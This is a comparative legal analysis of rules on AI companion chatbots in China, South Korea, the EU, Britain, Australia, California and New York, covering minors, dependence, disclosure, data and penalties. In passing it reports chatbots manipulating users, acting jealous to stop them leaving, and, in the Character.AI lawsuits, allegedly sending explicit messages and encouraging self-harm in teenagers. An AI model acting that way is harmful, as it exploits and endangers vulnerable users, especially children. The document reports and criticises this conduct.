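China's measures on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are covered only if they involve this kind of interaction. The measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

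No provider may offer a minor a virtual partner or relative, so offering a minor a bot presented as an older sister, like Billie, would break the rule. Providers need a guardian's consent to offer other companions to users under 14. They must also identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls, which let a parent block particular characters.

Adults may still have virtual partners, but the provider can't cater to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also can't manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or aim to replace social contact. If a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to keep them talking. A chatbot that acts jealous when a user tries to leave would be hard to defend under this rule.

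Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that platforms must send reminders every two hours to users who seem overly reliant on the service. But in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026), Article 18 requires platforms to remind all users after every two hours of continuous use, and to show those with signs of dependence a prominent notice that the content comes from AI. Under Article 18, the user in XiaoIce's record session of 29 hours and 33 minutes would have received 14 of the two-hour reminders. New York's rules would have required a notice at the start and nine more during the session. For a child in California, the session would normally have ended after an hour.

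China also regulates companion chatbots' data more closely than New York or California does. Training data must come from lawful sources. Users must be able to copy and delete their chats, and the provider needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information in them. A company would therefore probably need users' specific consent to train a model on their sexual conversations.

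Before launch, the provider must send the authorities a safety assessment that covers the chatbot's training data, its users' ages and its response to emergencies, among other things. The provider must do another when the chatbot reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. Luda had about 320,000 users two weeks after its launch, so it would have passed the second threshold by then. App stores must check these assessments before they list a companion.

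The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly a third of Scatter Lab's penalty in 2021. But the authorities can order the service to close, which would cost a large company far more. The measures give users a way to complain but no right to damages.

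Several companies withdrew their companions rather than adapt them. Tencent removed its companion service from the chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued theirs, on Doubao and Qianwen, the day the measures took effect. Alibaba closed its service immediately, while ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to its sister app, Maoxiang. Sixth Tone reports that many of these users then moved to other chatbots, which began to require proof of identity.

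### South Korea, Europe and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product is based on generative AI, and must label what the AI produces. The maximum fine is 30 million won, but when the act took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, but companionship isn't one of those fields.

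The duty about generative AI clearly covers Luda 2.0 and Zeta, but it arguably wouldn't have covered the first Luda, because that was a retrieval chatbot. South Korean companies can also follow the voluntary chatbot guidelines that Scatter Lab helped write, and PIPA still governs their use of personal data.

A similar disclosure duty under the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. An app sold as an "AI girlfriend" may fit this exception, but a character with a human face and a mark of authenticity in an ordinary messaging app probably wouldn't. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

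The AI Act also forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover. A regulator would have to show that the system materially distorted a child's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which is harder to prove than a missing notice. The act gives users no right to damages, but they can complain to the authorities. Data protection law, under which Italy fined Replika's developer, also continues to apply.

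Under Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, an app's duties depend on how it works. A site where users share the characters they write has to assess and reduce the risks to children, and services that publish pornography need highly effective age checks. A companion that talks privately to one user and contains no pornography could fall outside the act. Ministers announced in early 2026 that they would extend the act to more chatbots, so a company should check the current text before relying on this gap. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue.

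Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 explicitly cover companion chatbots. They require services that can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages and keep that material from children. The eSafety Commissioner enforces the codes, and courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the Character.AI lawsuits

In the United States, a company can face legal trouble even where no law mentions companion chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In January 2025, three organisations sent the FTC a complaint about Replika's developer, Luka. Mills reports that they accused the company of faking testimonials and using manipulative tactics to sell upgrades.

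In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, among them Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companions and how they make money from engagement. Outside groups can file a complaint without the FTC acting on it, and the commission uses orders of this kind to study an industry, so neither step is a finding against anyone. A company can still use the questions as a guide to which records to keep.

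The lawsuits against Character.AI have had more visible consequences. According to Mills, the company settled five of them in January 2026. The families alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides by sending explicit messages and encouraging self-harm. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died. He had become attached to a character based on a young queen from *Game of Thrones*.

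In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The case settled before a jury decided whether the company was at fault, so other families can cite the ruling in their arguments but cannot rely on it as a firm precedent.

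Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. Texas's attorney general is investigating whether the company deceptively offered mental health services to children, an inquiry that Mills dates to March 2026. California's statutes don't bar claims like these, so a company that fully complies with SB 243 can still lose a defective-design case.

### One flirtatious persona in eight sets of rules

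Suppose a company wants to release Mina, a chatbot that plays a flirtatious 20-year-old student and talks to users of any age. Mina uses a generative model, and users can share their own versions of the character. The table lists the main requirements, except those under general privacy and criminal law.

| Place | What the company would have to do | Penalty or damages | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
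| California, December 2026 | Correct any impression that Mina is human; publish a suicide protocol; remind known minors to take breaks and block explicit images for them | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Anyone who suffers an injury |
| California, from July 2027 | Determine ages or treat everyone as a child; take reasonable measures against romance with under-18s; limit their use | Up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | Prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
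| New York | Tell all users that Mina isn't human, at the start and every three hours; detect suicidal users | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |
| China | Keep minors away from Mina as a partner; submit a safety assessment; avoid obscene content even with adults | Up to 200,000 yuan, or closure | Cyberspace authorities and other agencies |
| South Korea | Say in advance that Mina is AI, and label its output | Up to 30 million won | Science ministry |
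| European Union | Disclose that Mina is AI unless this is obvious; avoid exploiting children's age | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for non-disclosure; €35 million or 7% for exploitation | National authorities |
| Britain | Assess and reduce risks to children; check ages if there is pornography | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | Ofcom |
| Australia | Check ages before allowing sexual conversations | Up to A$49.5 million | eSafety Commissioner |

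Under New York's current companion law, the chatbot Mina could flirt with a 14-year-old for hours, as long as the required notices appeared on time. South Korea's AI Basic Act wouldn't prevent this either. In China, the company would have to turn off romantic interaction for that user or block the user's access.

The simplest design for all these places would have two modes. Adults who had passed an age check could turn on flirting, and everyone else would get a companion that never flirts. The company would use the strictest notice timetable everywhere and program Mina never to claim to be human, even to adults. This would go further than some of the laws require, but would be cheaper than maintaining a different character for each country. It would also pass most of the tests a careful reviewer would run.

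### Gender, apparent age and abuse of the bot

None of these rules mentions the persona's gender, so a company could make all its companions obliging young women and still comply with every rule in the table. The rules against romance with minors apply equally to boyfriend and girlfriend personas, and China's ban would cover virtual brothers as well as virtual sisters.

The rules on companion chatbots take the user's age into account but barely address the persona's stated age. A company would have the same duties whether its chatbot was presented as a woman of 20 or 60.

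Criminal law addresses how old a sexual character looks, at least in extreme cases. South Korea's law on child sexual abuse material, for example, covers depictions that viewers can clearly recognise as children. It might apply to a sexual character with a childlike body and a school uniform, whatever age the profile gives. It would probably not settle the dispute over how old Ani looks.

Two proposals come closer to regulating the persona itself. New York's A10379 would forbid chatbots from misleading minors by posing as a real or invented person, according to Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots*. Depending on how courts read "mislead", a company might have to give teenagers an openly artificial character instead of one presented as a 20-year-old with a home town and a dog. In China, the cyberspace regulator has published draft rules on "digital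 virtual humans", which the law firm Han Kun (2026) describes in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* as filling a gap in the rules on virtual appearance.

No rule protects the bot from abuse or tells a company how to respond when users abuse it. China forbids companions to use verbal violence against users but has no matching rule for users. The closest provision is Article 7 of its measures, under which the state will encourage the public to use these services with good manners. This is a public education goal and imposes no duty on users.

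Punishing abusive users can conflict with an operator's other duties. If a child's conversations show serious self-harm or a risk of it, SB 1119 can require the operator to preserve them for at least three years, and the operator can't delete the account during that time. The operator could still suspend the child's access, but someone should first check whether the abusive messages came from a child in crisis.

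### What the rules take from adult users

ABC News reports that Li Linlin, who lost her AI boyfriend in China, never got to say goodbye to him. She compared the closure to her parents separating them. Other users uninstalled the apps in protest, urged people to call the authorities, or uploaded old chats to different apps to try to revive their companions. Many adults grieved similarly when Luka restricted Replika's romantic features in 2023.

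The Chinese measures don't ban adults' virtual partners, so the companies removed more than the text required. But the text gave them reason to worry, because a company can check whether a user is 17 much more easily than it can judge whether it has catered to an adult "excessively". Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba make most of their money elsewhere and had little reason to take the risk for a companion feature.

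The adults' objection is therefore strongest against vague rules about dependence. A regulator could instead ban particular conduct, such as sending guilt-inducing notifications or obstructing a user who wants to leave. China's measures do offer users some help by requiring notice before a closure where possible and letting them copy their chats. Neither would bring Li's companion back, because a persona depends on the model behind it as well as the chats.

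### Speech and age checks

An adult who writes a love story with a chatbot is doing something close to reading or writing fiction, and governments usually need a good reason to interfere with that. This argument is weaker against limits on a company's sales tactics, or against a required notice that the character is AI. It also applies to children, though less strongly. A 16-year-old may learn something from a fictional romance, and a nervous company may block every conversation about relationships. SB 1119 tries to prevent the worst result of such blocking by stating that bots may give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

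China's measures raise a much more serious concern about speech. They ban companions from producing content that endangers the nation's "honour", violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the government's term for unwelcome accounts of the past. These limits apply to private conversations with adults and have nothing to do with emotional dependence. Another country could copy the measures' protections for minors without copying these limits.

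Age checks also burden adults, who may have to identify themselves to prove they aren't children. Chinese providers must collect users' ages and contact details for a guardian or other emergency contact, and some now ask for identity documents. Character.AI began checking ages with selfies in early 2026, according to Mills. If Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat had stored identity documents with their users' conversations, their 2025 leak could have exposed far more.

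California's approach is less intrusive, because the operating system or app store passes on only an age bracket and the companion company doesn't need to see a document. It is also easier to get around, since a child can use a parent's phone. A company can avoid age checks by giving everyone the children's version, but adults would then lose romance and, without a linked parent account, long conversations.

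SB 1119 could have done more for privacy. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, an earlier version defined an "ephemeral mode" that would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours. The final text omits this mode, but it does forbid companies to sell children's data or use it for most purposes other than running the service. That would seem to rule out using children's chats to build a new chatbot.

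### Whether regulation stifles innovation

On 11 January 2021, the day Scatter Lab suspended Luda, Kakao Games chief executive Namgung Hoon wrote that he feared regulation would stifle innovation again. According to Bu in *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*, Namgung argued that Luda had merely exposed hatred that already existed among young people, and that society, not the AI, should reflect on this. He accepted that Luda's answers would be unacceptable from a teacher or counsellor character, but saw Luda as only one character, with countless others still to come.

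He was right about the number of characters. But Scatter Lab stayed in business after the PIPC's penalty. It released Luda 2.0 the following year and later built Zeta, which is much larger. Losing its old data may have pushed it to adopt a generative model sooner. This is only one company, though, and we can't learn from it about founders who saw the case and decided not to start. The worldwide growth in companion apps up to 2025 doesn't answer the objection either, because it happened before most of these laws existed.

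The California Assembly's *AB 2023*, an analysis of a bill closely related to SB 1119, includes objections from both sides. The American Innovators Network argues that the cost of the rules would burden startups disproportionately, while a children's advocacy group at the University of San Diego argues that the rules don't go far enough. SB 1119's long exemption from audits addresses much of the startups' complaint but leaves many small companion apps without an independent check.

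The breadth of a rule matters more than whether there is one. In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using a wide range of human-like chatbots, with penalties of $25,000 per violation. Newsday reported that the industry had warned the bill would also take away useful tools such as AI tutors. The law Newsom signed a year later restricts what companion chatbots may do with children and does not restrict tutoring.

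China now has such rules too, so competition with China is a poor reason to avoid them. *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can’t make men listen* (2026) notes that the final measures are much weaker than the draft, which suggests that regulators listened to the industry. It also notes that parts of the measures closely resemble a Californian law. The measures still led three of China's largest technology companies to close companion services. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told ABC News that she doubted this would hold back the technology much, because the companies were already working on alternatives.
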